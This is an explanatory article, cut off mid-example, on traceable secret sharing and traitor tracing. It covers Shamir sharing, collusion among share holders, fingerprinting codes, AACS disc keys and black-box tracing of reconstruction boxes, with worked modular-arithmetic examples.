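# Traceable secret sharing and the accountability of share holders who leak

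## What does it mean to hold a share, and how can shares leak?

Secret sharing is a method in cryptography for dividing a secret among several parties so that only a large enough group of them can recover it. In a t-out-of-n scheme, n holders have one share each. Any t shares are enough to reconstruct the secret, and t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. The secret's owner deals out the shares, and the holders are usually servers or the companies that run them. People use the method to protect signing keys, passwords, sealed bids and confidential files.

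Secret sharing protects the secret only against groups of fewer than t holders. Any t holders can recover it, with or without the owner's permission, and ordinary schemes leave no evidence of which holders took part. Traceable secret sharing, introduced in 2021, is meant to let an owner who obtains leaked shares identify whose they were and prove it to others. Traitor tracing, a related technique from 1994, deals with leaked decryption keys.

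### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With physical locks, the smallest solution needs 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's scheme instead gives each person a single number.

Shamir's secret sharing relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and t points fix a polynomial of degree t − 1. The owner makes the secret the constant term of such a polynomial, picks the other coefficients at random, and gives each holder the polynomial's value at a different point. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, so only the remainder after division by that prime counts.

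Take a secret of 6, a threshold of 3 and the prime 11. Suppose the owner draws the random coefficients 3 and 4:

q(X) = 6 + 3X + 4X² (mod 11)

The holder at point 2 gets q(2) = 28, which leaves a remainder of 6. This equals the secret by coincidence, and the holder cannot tell. The holder at point 3 gets q(3) = 51, which leaves 7, and the holder at point 5 gets q(5) = 121, which leaves 0. The three holders recover the secret by interpolation. For points 2, 3 and 5, this means multiplying their remainders by 5, 6 and 1 respectively and adding the results: 5·6 + 6·7 + 1·0 = 72, which leaves 6.

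Without the third share, the holders at 2 and 5 cannot determine the secret. The polynomial 1 + X + 9X² also has the value 6 at point 2 and 0 at point 5, and its constant term is 1. Exactly one polynomial fits their shares for each of the eleven possible secrets, and all eleven are equally likely. No amount of computing power helps, because the two shares contain no information about the secret.

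Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques with a key shared among its executives, any three of whom can sign. A dishonest executive then needs at least two accomplices to forge a signature. The paper does not discuss what should happen to an executive who finds accomplices.

Additive sharing is simpler. The owner picks random numbers that add up to the secret, and every share is needed to recover it. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) splits the number 5 into 201 and 60, which add up to 261 and leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 256.

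### Computing without reassembling

Servers can also compute on a secret while it stays in shares. This is called secure multi-party computation (MPC), a protocol by which parties jointly compute on data that none of them sees whole. To turn the shared 5 into 3·5 + 2, the first server computes 3·201 + 2, which leaves 93 modulo 256, and the second computes 3·60 = 180. The results add up to 273, which leaves the correct answer, 17, and the servers exchanged no messages. Addition never requires messages, nor does multiplication by a publicly known number. Multiplying two shared values is harder because the product includes cross terms, in which one server's piece of the first value is multiplied by the other server's piece of the second, and neither server has both pieces. The servers must therefore exchange messages, which they mask with random numbers so that the messages reveal nothing. Comparisons,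 such as testing whether a number is negative, need messages too. Neural networks consist of huge numbers of multiplications with comparisons in between, so running one on shares is slow.

There are two reasons to put up with that for the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can run. The first is confidentiality. In *SecureRouter* (2026), a system for running models on secret-shared data, the user and the model provider each keep one additive share of every value, which hides the user's data from the provider and the provider's weights from the user. The second is control. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses "shared model governance" for arrangements in which nobody can train or run a model unless all the parties agree, and lists MPC as one way to achieve this. Sharing the weights for either reason also protects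 them against theft, because a thief who breaks into fewer than t servers gets only random-looking numbers.

Shares of weights differ from pieces of weights. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, wanted a method with less overhead than MPC and proposed that each party hold a different subset of the model's actual parameters. The safety of this method depends on how much training it would take to fill in the missing parameters, which in their experiments depended more on the type and location of those parameters than on their number. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, have a similar aim for models that many participants train and serve together. Each participant processes only a part of the model, and none of them ever has access to a full set of weights. Someone who holds such a part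 has real weights and may learn something from them, whereas someone who holds one secret share learns nothing about the weights from it, and Shamir's proof of this does not depend on how hard anything is to compute.

### Pooling happens outside the protocol

Everything so far assumes that holders keep their shares to themselves. Such holders are usually called "non-colluding", which Pentyala and colleagues define to mean that the servers do not combine what they see. Nothing in the protocol enforces this assumption.

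Cryptographers distinguish two ways for a server to misbehave. An active cheater departs from the protocol, for instance by sending a wrong value. This can leave evidence, because the other servers receive the value and can check it, though this takes extra work. A passive cheater follows the protocol but misuses the information it receives. Pooling, where holders combine their shares outside the protocol, is passive in this sense. For example, one operator might copy a file from a disk and send it to another over a private channel, while both servers keep answering requests as before. The protocol messages don't change, so an honest party can't detect pooling by checking them.

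Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that if t holders send each other their shares, the owner cannot even tell that it happened, let alone prove it, unless she can listen in on the channel between them. A follow-up paper, *Strong Secret Sharing with Snitching*, contrasts this with consensus protocols, which a blockchain's computers use to agree on its contents. In those protocols, the other parties can detect and punish active misbehaviour, whereas leakage is often impossible to detect (abstract in a news listing by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, IACR, 2025).

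The colluders also don't have to trust each other with their shares. As Dziembowski's group point out, they can run their own MPC protocol, with their shares as the private inputs, and learn only the secret or whatever fact about it they want. A colluder who later wanted to confess would then have no copy of anyone else's share to show.

### Three kinds of leak

What an owner can hope to trace depends on how many holders colluded and on what they passed on. There are three cases:

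- (a) Fewer than t holders sell a reconstruction box, a program with their shares inside that outputs the secret when the buyer feeds it the missing shares.
- (b) At least t holders recover the secret and hand it over.
- (c) At least t holders recover the secret, or could, and sell the use of it, either as a program or as a service.

Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, model a leak as a reconstruction box. In the small example above, the holders at points 2 and 5 could write a program that contains their two values and takes one more share as input. A buyer who enters the share at point 3 gets back the number 6. The program is useless on its own, so it appeals to a buyer who already has other shares or expects to get them. The sellers can combine, disguise and process their shares in any way that still lets the program work, so the shares may not be readable in the code.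 Boneh's group therefore want a tracing method that needs only black-box access, which means submitting queries and seeing the answers without reading the code. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, consider the same kind of box for schemes where the rule for who may reconstruct is more complicated than a minimum number of holders.

Once t holders collude, they can reconstruct the secret and sell it directly, without needing a box that takes the missing shares as input. The number 6 is the same whichever three holders computed it, so the secret alone does not identify who leaked it.

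Selling the use of a secret makes most sense when the secret is a key. In threshold decryption, n holders have shares of a decryption key, and any t of them can together decrypt a message without assembling the key. In *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026) explain that in traditional schemes of this sort, t or more holders can combine their key shares into a pirate decoder, a program that decrypts any properly formed message, with no risk that anyone will trace it to them. The holders could sell the program, or they could keep it and run an anonymous service that decrypts messages a buyer sends one at a time. Holders of a shared AI model could similarly hand over the weights, or keep them on their own machines and secretly answer a buyer's prompts.

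Once t holders have colluded, finding someone's share in a buyer's hands does not prove that this person leaked it. As Boneh, Partap and Rotem explain in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, t holders can compute every other party's key share in most common schemes. In the example, the holders at 2, 3 and 5 can work out the whole polynomial, and with it the share at point 1, which is 2, and the share at point 4, which is 5. They can then sell those two shares, which belong to people who did nothing.

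### The collector's offer

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) introduced the subject with an example. Alice has stored a secret on n servers with a t-out-of-n scheme. Trudy wants the secret, so she publicly offers 100 dollars and a guarantee of immunity to each server that submits its share.

Trudy provides this immunity by technical means. She publishes a function for each server, and the server submits the function's output on its share instead of the raw share. The function might strip out anything that could identify the server, or encrypt the share so that only Trudy's reconstruction box can read it. She can still check that she is getting what she pays for, for example by testing whether the submitted values all lie on a single polynomial.

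Bob runs one of the servers. Business is bad and the 100 dollars would help, but a lawsuit from Alice would bankrupt him. He reads the scheme closely and concludes that he is safe even if Alice gets everything he submits. She dealt the shares, so she knows his and could have computed the same output herself, and no court could tell her evidence from a forgery. Bob also reasons that he should sell whatever the others do. If he is the only one to submit, Trudy learns nothing and no harm is done, and if many others submit, refusing would only lose him the money.

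Every other server can reason the same way, so t holders can contribute to a leak without conspiring, because each deals with Trudy alone. Goyal's group later let servers combine their shares before submitting, but only in groups smaller than t, since t servers could reconstruct the secret without Trudy. The collector's offer therefore resembles the reconstruction box, except that the shares arrive as separate submissions and the box has no secrets inside it.

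### What the owner needs to be able to prove

To end Bob's immunity, a scheme needs two procedures besides sharing and reconstruction. The first is a tracer, which takes the leaked material and a tracing key (whatever the owner kept from the time of dealing) and outputs the name of a holder with evidence against that holder. Alice or an investigator can run the tracer, but must first obtain the material, for example by buying the box. The second is a judge, which decides from the evidence whether the holder is guilty. A court could be the judge, as could a program on a blockchain that has taken deposits from the holders.

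Traceability, the first of two demands, means that a working box or decoder can be traced to at least one holder who helped build it, with evidence that the judge accepts. Tracing need not identify every such holder or always succeed. Goyal's group require only that it succeed with non-negligible probability, so that a holder who sells always runs some risk. They count a box as working if it can tell shares of one secret from shares of another noticeably better than by guessing, even if it can't output the secret. Boneh and colleagues, in their work on reconstruction boxes, require a box that outputs the complete secret.

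Non-imputability means that nobody can forge evidence against an honest holder, not even the owner conspiring with every other holder. It stops Alice from collecting damages from a server that did nothing wrong. Traceability is also of little use without it, as Bob saw, because a judge has no reason to believe evidence that the accuser could have made up.

Ordinary Shamir sharing fails here because the owner knows every share. Signing the shares before dealing them doesn't solve this, since a holder can remove the signature and pass on only the number, and the owner can sign shares and plant them. It is better to deal each share through a small MPC protocol between owner and holder, so that the owner never learns the share. If the share is unpredictable enough, she can then no longer forge evidence from it. But she now has to recognise a share she has never seen, after Trudy's function has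 removed everything except what the box needs. Goyal and colleagues found it unclear whether an owner in that position could trace anyone.

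## How does traitor tracing find whose keys are inside a pirate decoder?

Traitor tracing is 27 years older than traceable secret sharing and deals with a simpler situation, in which every key holder can decrypt alone. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) is about finding the source of a leak when many people have legitimate access to the same data. Pay television became the standard example. A provider broadcasts one encrypted signal, and every subscriber has a box with keys that decrypt it. Some subscribers (the traitors) extract their keys and build a pirate decoder, which they sell to people who don't pay. The provider obtains one of these decoders and wants to know whose keys are in it.

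If all subscribers had the same key, the provider could not tell from a pirate decoder who had leaked it. The provider could instead give every subscriber a different key. It would then encrypt the programme once under a fresh random key and send it with an "enabling block", which has one entry per subscriber containing the fresh key encrypted for that subscriber. Pay-television systems replace the fresh key every few seconds. With a million subscribers, 16 bytes an entry and a new key every five seconds, the provider would have to broadcast 16 megabytes of entries with each change.

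Chor and colleagues shortened the block by giving subscribers different combinations of keys from a much smaller stock. In their simplest scheme, the stock is arranged in rows, and each subscriber gets one random key from every row. The provider splits the fresh key into one piece per row, much like additive secret sharing, and encrypts each piece under every key in its row. Each subscriber can decrypt one copy of each piece and combine the pieces to recover the fresh key. A pirate decoder needs a key from every row to do the same, and those keys came from the traitors. The tracer accuses the subscriber whose keys match the decoder's in the most rows.

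According to Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, catching one of c traitors among n subscribers with error probability ε takes 4c·log₂(n/ε)/3 rows of 4c keys each. For ten traitors, a million subscribers and an error probability of one in a thousand, this gives 399 rows of 40 keys, or about 16,000 entries instead of a million. The decoder needs a key from each of the 399 rows, so at least one of the ten traitors supplies 40 or more. An innocent subscriber has a 1 in 40 chance of matching the decoder's key in any given row, and so matches about ten keys on average.

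Naor and Pinkas (1998), in *Threshold Traitor Tracing*, cut the block further by tracing only decoders that work more often than some chosen rate. A provider may be content with this because few viewers will want a decoder that fails in one minute out of ten. The block then needs only 4c entries, which is 40 in the example. (The "threshold" in the title is this success rate and is unrelated to threshold decryption.) Their tracer also doesn't need to open the decoder, because it can feed the decoder broadcasts in which some entries are junk and see whether the decoder still works.

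### Marking copies so that a mixture still points to a source

Fingerprinting codes are easiest to explain with films. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), a paper that applies such codes to text from language models, uses the example of a distributor who sends copies to reviewers before a release. Suppose the distributor makes two almost identical versions of every scene, called 0 and 1, and gives each reviewer a different sequence of versions. This sequence is the reviewer's codeword. If one reviewer leaks a copy, the distributor reads off the codeword and knows who it was. Two reviewers who collude can do better by comparing their copies and mixing them:

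| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Scene 5 | Scene 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A (colluder) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reviewer B (colluder) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reviewer C (innocent) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaked copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B have identical versions of scenes 1, 3 and 5, so they can't tell that those scenes are marked, and their leaked copy must include those versions. They can choose either version of each of the other three scenes, so they can leak any of eight copies. This example relies on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ. Boneh and Shaw built fingerprinting codes based on this assumption in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*.

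Six scenes are far too few to identify the colluders reliably. The leaked copy agrees with A in five scenes and with B in four, but it also agrees in five with C, who is innocent. A longer code makes such coincidences rare, but when two people collude and each scene has only two versions, no code can rule them out completely. The length of Boneh and Shaw's code grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Gábor Tardos later reduced this to the square.

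In Tardos's code, the distributor draws a secret probability p for each position, more often near 0 or 1 than near one half, and then gives each copy a 1 in that position with probability p. To trace a leaked copy, the distributor looks at the positions where it has a 1 and scores every suspect:

- a suspect who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p);
- a suspect who has a 0 there loses √(p/(1 − p)).

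At a position with p = 0.1, a matching suspect gains 3 and a non-matching one loses 1/3. Sharing a rare mark with the leaked copy counts for much more than sharing a common one. An innocent person's codeword is independent of the leaked copy, so their expected score at this position is 0.1·3 − 0.9·(1/3) = 0. Their score has mean 0 and variance 1 at every position. Over m positions, their total therefore stays within a few multiples of √m of zero, except with tiny probability.

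The colluders' scores behave differently. Added together, they grow in proportion to m however the colluders mix their copies, and at least one of the c colluders must have at least a c-th of the total. The tracer can tell this person from the innocent if m/c is well above √m, which means that m has to be well above c². This is where the square comes from. Blayer and Tassa give Tardos's length as

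m = 100·c²·⌈ln(n/ε)⌉

where ε is the probability of accusing any innocent person at all and the brackets mean rounding up. The distributor accuses everyone whose score exceeds 20·c·⌈ln(n/ε)⌉.

The earlier example had ten colluders, a million copies and an error of one in a thousand. The natural logarithm of 10⁹ is 20.7, which rounds up to 21, so the code needs 100·100·21 = 210,000 marks. The accusation threshold is 4,200, and the standard deviation of an innocent person's score is at most √210,000, or about 458. With twenty colluders, the code needs 840,000 marks.

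The constant 100 is larger than necessary. In *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011), Laarhoven and de Weger also count the positions where the leaked copy has a 0, and prove that 23.79 is enough. That makes about 49,300 marks in the example, or nearly seven for each second of a two-hour film. Their constant falls towards 4.93 as coalitions get very large, and *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) gives 2 as the lower limit for any scheme against large coalitions. In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, a constant below 8 was usually enough even when the pirates used their best strategy. These results leave some room to shorten the code, but its length still grows with the square of the coalition size.

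Blayer and Tassa argue that accusing an innocent person is much worse than missing a pirate once, since pirates tend to repeat themselves, so the two errors don't have to be equally rare. A tracer that misses three leaks out of four still catches someone after four leaks on average, and it can use a shorter code. If there are more than c colluders, a tracer using Tardos's code may fail to find anyone, but it's no more likely to accuse an innocent person.

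The same codes work for decryption keys. The provider creates two keys for every position of the code, and each subscriber gets the one that matches their codeword. For each broadcast, the provider picks a position at random and encrypts the content key under both keys for that position, so every subscriber can decrypt one of the two entries. A tracer can replace one entry with junk and learn from the decoder's response which of the two keys it has. Repeating this for each position reveals the decoder's codeword. The marking assumption has a firmer basis for keys than for films, where it depends on how well the marks are hidden. Colluders who all have the 0 key for a position can't decrypt what the provider encrypts under the 1 key.

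The block now has two entries however many subscribers there are, but each subscriber now has to store 210,000 keys in the example with Tardos's original constant. If any number of subscribers might collude, the number of keys per subscriber grows roughly with n², as Boneh, Sahai and Waters (2006) point out in *Fully Collusion Resistant Traitor Tracing with Short Ciphertexts and Private Keys*.

### Switching off one key at a time

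Boneh, Sahai and Waters took a different route that needs no code. They number the subscribers from 1 to n and use an encryption method called private linear broadcast encryption. With it, the tracer can produce a ciphertext for any index i from 1 to n + 1 that only the keys numbered i or higher can read. The method has to satisfy three conditions:

- a ciphertext for index 1 looks just like an ordinary broadcast;
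- nobody can read a ciphertext for index n + 1;
- nobody without key i can tell a ciphertext for index i from one for index i + 1.

To trace a decoder, the tracer sends it many random messages at each index, counts how many it decrypts correctly, and accuses subscriber i if the success rate drops noticeably between i and i + 1. Suppose there are five subscribers, and the decoder contains keys 2 and 4 and picks one of them at random each time:

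| Index of the ciphertext | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys that can read it | 1–5 | 2–5 | 3–5 | 4–5 | 5 | none |
| Decoder's success rate | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The rate drops after index 2 and again after index 4, so the tracer accuses subscribers 2 and 4. The pirates could instead build a decoder that tries key 4 whenever key 2 fails. The rate would then stay at 100% up to index 4 and drop to zero after it. The owner of key 2 would escape, but the pirates can't eliminate every drop.

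The proof is an averaging argument. Let rᵢ be the decoder's success rate at index i. At index 1 the ciphertexts look like ordinary broadcasts, so r₁ is the rate s at which the decoder works for its customers. At index n + 1 nobody can read anything, so the rate is practically zero. The individual drops have to add up to the difference:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₊₁) = r₁ − rₙ₊₁ ≈ s

The n drops average about s/n, so at least one is as large as that average. Boneh, Sahai and Waters use s/(2n) to leave a margin for the tiny success rate at the end. If the success rate drops after index i, the decoder contains key i, because without that key it couldn't tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart and would do equally well on both.

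With a million subscribers and a perfect decoder, the guaranteed drop is only one in two million, and the tracer would need an enormous number of queries to measure it. Real cases should be easier because only the traitors' own keys can cause a noticeable drop, so with ten traitors at least one drop is about a tenth of s or more. The tracer can also test the middle index, keep the half in which the rate falls more, and repeat, instead of testing every index. If the decoder contains a single key, about twenty halvings are enough to find it among a million.

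Tracing depends on the decoder answering each query as if it were the first. The tracer's ciphertexts aren't genuine broadcasts, and a decoder that stored earlier queries could detect the pattern and stop working. Boneh, Sahai and Waters therefore assume that the decoder has no memory, and Naor and Pinkas assume that the tracer can reset it.

These schemes also assume an honest tracer. The provider knows every key and could frame a customer, so the schemes lack non-imputability for the same reason as ordinary Shamir sharing. Birgit Pfitzmann raised this problem early on and proposed a joint protocol for creating each key, which still lets the provider trace a real decoder. Naor and Pinkas considered that protocol too inefficient and noted that there was little evidence of service providers framing their customers in similar ways. Trusting the provider may be good enough when it is a television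 company with a reputation to protect, but an owner who wants large damages from a server operator will have to convince a more sceptical judge.

### Shrinking the ciphertext

Private linear broadcast encryption is easy to build if size doesn't matter. The provider sends one entry per subscriber, and the tracer puts junk in the entries below i. Only the subscriber concerned can tell that an entry is junk. But this is the million-entry block again, and research since then has mostly been about making it smaller. According to *Building Efficient Fully Collusion Resilient Traitor Tracing and Revocation Schemes*, by Garg and colleagues, every scheme before 2006 that was designed to withstand up to t colluders had ciphertexts that grew at least in proportion to t. Protection against collusions of any size therefore required ciphertexts about as large as those of the trivial scheme.

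Boneh, Sahai and Waters reduced the ciphertext to the order of √n entries for n subscribers by arranging the subscribers in a square grid. The ciphertext has an entry for each row and each column, so a million subscribers in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns need about 2,000 entries instead of a million. Each subscriber combines the entries for their row and column using an algebraic operation called a pairing. The tracer switches off subscribers row by row, from left to right within each row.

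The difficulty is to spoil a column for one row without spoiling it for the others. Each column entry therefore has two parts. To switch off everyone before row i and column j, the tracer does the following:

1. It fills the entries for rows before i with junk, so nobody in those rows can decrypt.
2. It spoils one of the two parts in every column before j.
3. It prepares the entry for row i so that decryption there needs both parts of the column entry, which works only from column j onwards.
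4. It prepares the entries for later rows so that they use only the unspoiled part, and everyone there can still decrypt.

Goyal, Koppula and Waters (2019), in *Collusion Resistant Traitor Tracing from Learning with Errors*, first presented in 2018, made ciphertexts much smaller. Their size grows only as a power of log n, and when n is a million, log n (to base 2) is about 20. The scheme's security depends on the difficulty of the learning-with-errors problem, which is to solve a system of linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. Earlier schemes built from program obfuscation had ciphertexts this small, but this was the first such scheme proven secure under a standard assumption.

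In their survey of later work, Boneh, Partap and Rotem mention a simpler version of this scheme by Chen and colleagues. They also describe how Mark Zhandry used pairings to make the ciphertext, the public key and the subscribers' keys grow only with the cube root of n, which is 100 for a million subscribers. Gong, Luo and Wee then made the subscribers' keys constant in size. These growth rates leave out constant factors, so they don't show which scheme would be smallest for a given number of users. But for ordinary traitor tracing, the length of the ciphertext is no longer the main obstacle.

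### Tracing on discs

Traitor tracing has been in commercial use since the 2000s. Hongxia Jin and Jeffery Lotspiech of IBM write in *Hybrid Traitor Tracing* that they took part in what they believe was the first large-scale deployment. The best-documented system is the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which encrypts films on Blu-ray and HD-DVD discs. Each disc has a header from which players can derive the film's key, unless the AACS authority has blacklisted them. By varying the headers, the authority can make different players use different keys in that derivation, so a leaked key narrows down its possible sources.

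Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton University blog, reported in early 2007 that attackers had extracted title keys, each of which opens one film, from software players and put them on websites. Then someone using the name Arnezami published a processing key, an intermediate key that players derive from the header. It apparently opened every disc then on sale, because of a quirk in how the authority had selected these keys. In theory, the headers let the authority track down a compromised player, but the post *AACS: Slow Start on Traitor Tracing* described how slow the authority had been to begin doing this. The authority can change the headers on future discs, but it can't change the keys obtainable from discs already in the shops.

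AACS also had a way to trace leaked title keys, called sequence keys. Some segments of a disc come in several versions, and different players can decrypt different ones, so a pirated copy shows which players it could have come from. In January 2007, the blog Freedom to Tinker said that sequence keys didn't seem to matter yet. Two years later, Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu's *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts* still described AACS as the only known system that could both trace pirated content and disable the keys behind it. Jin and Lotspiech explain in *Renewable Traitor Tracing* that disabling a key complicates later tracing, because each new disc has to lock out the known traitors while still helping to identify new ones.

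### When no key leaves the traitor's hands

A subscriber can leak a programme without giving anyone a key, by decrypting it at home and sending the result to others anonymously. The tracer then has no decoder to query. Naor and Pinkas said they did not try to prevent this. They relied on economics, since running a pirate television station is expensive and risky, while a set of keys is small and easy to sell. The internet has since made that argument much weaker. Fiat and Tassa (2003), in *Dynamic Traitor Tracing*, called re-broadcasting the "Achilles' heel" of such schemes.

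Fiat and Tassa's remedy is to mark the content and watch the pirate's channel while it's running. The provider divides the subscribers into groups, sends each group a differently marked version of the next minute, and sees which version turns up on the pirate channel. It then splits that group again. With two versions, the provider would find a single traitor among a million subscribers in about twenty minutes, if the pirate showed every minute. If there are several traitors, the provider needs at least one more version than there are traitors to identify them all with certainty. Sending several versions takes bandwidth, so Fiat and Tassa suggest protecting only a tenth of a film this way, because a pirate copy missing that tenth isn't worth much.

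The method requires content that can exist in several versions equally acceptable to users, and marks that the pirate can't remove. A film can carry many marks, but a password or a signing key can't carry any, because changing a single digit makes it useless. Even for television, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan see no hope of tracing a traitor who streams the programme over an anonymous channel. They regard tracing in general as a deterrent, not as "foolproof security".

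## How can a box built from fewer than a threshold of shares be traced?

Although a signing key can't carry a mark, its owner decides how to deal the shares, so she can put something in each share that only its holder has. The hard part is recovering this mark after colluders have processed the shares or locked them inside a program.

In traitor tracing, the provider can test a decoder with as many fresh ciphertexts as it likes, because the traitors' keys stay inside the decoder. Trudy's reconstruction box contains no secrets, so if Alice runs fresh shares through it, she learns only about those shares, which never belonged to Bob. Goyal and colleagues, who set out this problem in 2021, add that a traceable encryption scheme is easy to build if size doesn't matter, but that it wasn't clear whether a traceable secret sharing scheme could exist.

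### Reusing the value that Bob submitted

In their model, the tracer gets everything Trudy handled: her functions, the submitted values and her box, which the tracer can run as often as it likes. Alice might obtain all this because Trudy was her agent from the start, Trudy later sold it anonymously, or the police seized it. The tracer also has the owner's records of dealing the shares.

Bob submitted only one value, and the tracer can't make another like it without knowing his share, so it keeps Bob's value and replaces everyone else's. It deals fresh shares to the other servers, applies Trudy's functions to them, and feeds the results to the box together with Bob's original value. Goyal and colleagues designed their scheme so that the box's output then reveals information about a string hidden in Bob's share.

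The scheme starts from ordinary Shamir sharing. For a 128-bit secret, Bob's Shamir share is also 128 bits, but he never receives it directly. Each bit of the share corresponds to two random 128-bit strings. Bob has one, L, which the owner never sees, and the owner has the other, R, which serves as a mask. The bit is the inner product of L and R, which is 0 if the number of positions where both have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For example, the four-bit strings L = 1011 and R = 0110 both have a 1 only in the third position, so the bit is 1.

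The owner and holder run a small MPC protocol that picks L at random from the strings that give the right bit. The owner Shamir-shares each mask R among all the servers, with the same threshold t as for the secret. Any t servers can therefore recover the masks, compute their Shamir shares from the inner products, and interpolate the secret. Fewer than t servers get no information about the masks and can't compute even their own Shamir shares.

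This makes the shares large. For each bit of a 128-bit secret, a holder stores a string L and a share of the mask R, each 128 bits long. That comes to 32,768 bits, or 4 kilobytes, for a 16-byte secret. The size of a share grows with the square of the secret's length. An owner can cut a longer secret into 128-bit blocks and share each one separately, but each holder's share is still about 256 times as large as the secret.

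### Reading a string through a box that answers yes or no

Suppose the tracer could ask for the inner product of L with any string. If L is 1011, asking about 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 would reveal its four bits in order. If some of the answers are wrong, the tracer can ask about a random string and then about the same string with one bit flipped. When both answers are right, they differ exactly if L has a 1 at that position, and a majority vote over many such pairs gives the bit. This works as long as clearly more than three quarters of the answers are right. An algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 recovers L even when only slightly more than half of the answers are right. Goyal and colleagues need this algorithm because they want to trace boxes that are barely better than guessing.

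To query a string y, the tracer replaces the mask R with y. Bob's single Shamir share of the mask is compatible with every possible mask, so the tracer can deal the other servers new mask shares that combine with Bob's to give y. This changes the bit of Bob's Shamir share to the inner product of L and y. The tracer doesn't know this bit, so it guesses it and deals the other servers Shamir shares that fit the guess. If the box reacts as it does to valid shares, the guess was probably right.

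The tracer also has to find out which holder and which bit to work on. As in the argument for switching off decryption keys one at a time, it moves from valid shares of one secret to valid shares of another by changing one holder's share at a time, bit by bit. A box that can tell the two secrets apart must react to at least one of these changes, and it can't react to a change in the share of someone who submitted nothing. Because the tracer doesn't know L, it can't set a bit of Bob's share to a chosen value and can only randomise the bit by drawing a new mask. The path from one secret to the other therefore goes through random bits, which doubles the number of steps.

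Once the decoder has produced a string L, the tracer can check it against the owner's records, and any one of Bob's 128 strings is enough to convict him. But the proof guarantees success only with a certain probability. With ten holders, a threshold of six, and a box whose chance of giving a particular answer differs by one half between the two secrets, the guaranteed probability of tracing someone is about 34%. For a box that always tells the secrets apart, it is about 53%. Running the tracer again doesn't help, because its success depends mainly on the random numbers drawn when the owner dealt the shares. Even so, a one-in-three chance of bankruptcy should be enough to deter Bob from accepting 100 dollars.

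To handle servers that combine their shares before submitting them, the scheme needs a separate mask for every holder at every bit, so the shares also grow with the number of holders. The 2021 paper also covers servers that compute on a client's data. This takes further work because the scheme's shares, unlike Shamir's, can't simply be added together.

### Tracing a sealed program

In their 2024 paper on reconstruction boxes, Boneh and colleagues give the tracer much less information. The tracer has only black-box access to a box that f < t holders built and that takes the other t − f shares as input. The tracer doesn't see any submitted values or know how those holders processed their shares.

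A tracer that can handle this can also handle Trudy. It writes a program containing her functions, her box and the values that some of the servers submitted, and this program is a reconstruction box of the new kind. The limitation is that the box must output the whole secret, but Boneh and colleagues think that owners can accept this. An owner can run her secret through a randomness extractor before using it, a function that makes a few leaked bits of the original worthless to a buyer.

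Tracing is easier here in one respect, because the leaked shares stay inside the box from query to query, like the keys in a pirate decoder. This suggests a simple method of feeding the box each holder's real share in turn. Take the earlier box, which contains the shares at points 2 and 5 (prime 11, threshold 3, secret 6). Given the share at point 1, 3 or 4, it outputs 6. Given the share at point 2 or 5, it still has only two distinct points, too few to determine a parabola. The tracer accuses the holders of those two shares.

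This works for almost any threshold scheme if the set of possible shares is large enough, but the tracer must know the secret and every share, so nobody could trust the tracer's evidence. A box that sometimes fails would also make innocent holders look guilty.

### The polynomial whose roots are the leakers

Boneh and colleagues designed a tracer for Shamir sharing that doesn't need the secret or anyone's share. It measures how much the box's output changes when one input changes.

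Interpolation computes the secret as a weighted sum of the shares' values, and the weights depend only on the points. If the tracer feeds the box a value y at point x, and then y + 1 at the same point, the answer changes by exactly the weight on the fed value. The rest of the sum is the same both times and cancels out, including the leakers' values. For leakers at points 2 and 5, the weight is

2/(2 − x) · 5/(5 − x)

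and its inverse is

h(x) = (2 − x)(5 − x) / (2·5)

This h is a polynomial in x, and it is zero at 2 and at 5 and nowhere else. The tracer doesn't know its formula, but every pair of queries gives its value at one point. The procedure is:

1. Pick a point x and a value y, and note the box's answer.
2. Query the same point again with a value that is larger by a known amount, such as 1.
3. Subtract the first answer from the second and take the inverse of the difference. If the value rose by 1, this is h(x), and otherwise the tracer multiplies by the amount.
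4. Repeat this at f + 1 different points and interpolate h.
5. Factor h. Its roots are the leakers' points.

In the example, the tracer can use points 1, 3 and 4, with the values 0 and 1 each time. All numbers are modulo 11:

| Point fed | Answer for value 0 | Answer for value 1 | Change | Inverse of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

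The inverse of 8 is 7 because 8·7 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1, and the inverse of 6 is 2 because 6·2 = 12 does too. The parabola through (1, 7), (3, 2) and (4, 2) is

h(X) = −X² + 7X + 1

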